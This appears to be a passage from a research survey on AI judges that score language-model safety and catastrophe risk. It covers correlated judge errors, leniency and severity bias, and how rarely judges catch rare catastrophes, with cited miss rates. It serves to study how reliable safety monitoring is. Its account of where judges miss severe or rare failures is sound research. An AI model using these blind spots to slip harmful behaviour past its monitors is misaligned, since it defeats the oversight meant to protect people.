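If two judges each miss a catastrophe 20% of the time, both miss it 4% of the time when their errors are independent and 13.6% of the time when their errors have a correlation of 0.6. Correlation therefore weakens the veto rule, although it also reduces the rule's false alarms, because the judges' false alarms overlap. It does the most damage to Condorcet's argument for majority voting, which depends on independence. Worst-judge rules don't assume independence, but they need at least one judge to be right. On Kohli's 51 items all nine judges were wrong, so neither voting nor taking the worst case could have found the correct answer.

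### What a score means from case to case

In *FUSE* (2026), a study of dangerous capabilities, three experts in chemical and biological safety scored 50 conversations for how well a language model had resisted misuse. An AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored the same conversations from 0 to 100, with higher scores for safer behaviour. It ranked them much as the experts did (rank correlation 0.78) but was more lenient, scoring them 24 points higher on average. The gap was largest for the conversations the judge itself rated worst, at 40 points for those it called unsafe, compared with 31 for borderline ones and 17 for safe ones.

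On a second task the pattern reversed. The judge and the experts scored 50 answers for harmfulness, and the judge overstated the harm by 18 points on average but came closest to the experts on the most harmful answers. A designer couldn't correct the judge's scores on both tasks by subtracting the same number. The experts didn't share a scale either, as one averaged about 11 points below the other two on the first task.

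Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, warn that a judge can rank systems correctly and still downgrade severe failures. They compared AI judges of different sizes with GPT-5 on conversations from eight Norwegian safety scenarios. The smallest judge gave a rating of low or harmless to 44% of the cases that GPT-5 had rated critical or high. Two larger judges did so for about 10% of these cases, and GPT-5 itself did so for 4% on a second reading. These figures measure disagreement with GPT-5, itself an AI model, rather than error.

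If a judge missed 44% of mass poisonings, policy R's measured risk would fall from 0.5% to 0.28%, and a policy with a true risk of 1.7% would pass a 1% limit. With a 10% miss rate, the highest true risk that could pass would be about 1.1%.

AI judges are sometimes stricter than people. *Rating the Raters* (2026) places language models on a scale of hate speech that researchers had calibrated with human raters, and every model flagged comments more readily than the median person. More capable models tended to flag less, so replacing a judge with a newer one may shift the cut-off without anyone intending it. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a judge using a low cut-off of 2 on a five-point scale caught 91.5% to 95.2% of the harmful counselling replies that experts had flagged, but its overall agreement with the experts, corrected for chance, was only fair. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety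 Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that AI judges recognise explicit violence better than unsafe financial advice.

Limits on the average and on the CVaR are affected most when the meaning of scores changes, because both add scores together. Stochastic dominance and chance constraints rely on the order of the histories, which judges seem to get right more often, although a chance constraint's cut-off is still set on the judge's own scale. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) supports this distinction. In its tests on school essays, differences in strictness clearly affected absolute scores, but the study could not show that they affected which judges came out best.

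### From ordinary grading to catastrophes

Very little of this material concerns catastrophes. *FUSE* comes closest, but the judge called only eight of its 50 conversations unsafe. The finding about shared mistakes seems the most likely to carry over to catastrophes, because it appears in every task in the table, including the safety questions, and was strongest among the most capable judges. Abstention depends on instructions and thresholds that a designer can change. The errors in severity are the hardest to predict, since they changed direction between two tasks in one study.

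A catastrophe judge mostly reads about imaginary disasters. This is less of a problem than it may seem, since several of these studies also used simulated agents or scripted players. But a judge who calls an imagined nine-hour outage tolerable might think differently after living through one, and none of these experiments tests that.

Rarity is a bigger problem. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) reports that language models found harmful sentences in long texts less reliably as those sentences became rarer. A year of water-supply logs might contain only one line that reveals a poisoning. It also matters how rare catastrophes are across histories. Epstein's panel changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successes rose by only 8 because most of the changes cancelled out. About 72% of actions succeeded under the rulebook, so many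 outcomes could change in either direction. Under policy R, which has a measured risk of 0.5%, nearly all the changes would be false alarms, and reversing 1% of verdicts at random would raise the measured risk to about 1.5%.

Catastrophes are so rare that it is also hard to measure how often a judge misses them. A judge who recognised eight out of eight could still have a miss rate of up to about 31%, at 95% confidence. Finding 100 catastrophes by simulating policy R would take about 20,000 simulated years, so testers will usually have to invent them. The miss rate they measure will cover only the kinds of catastrophe they thought of.
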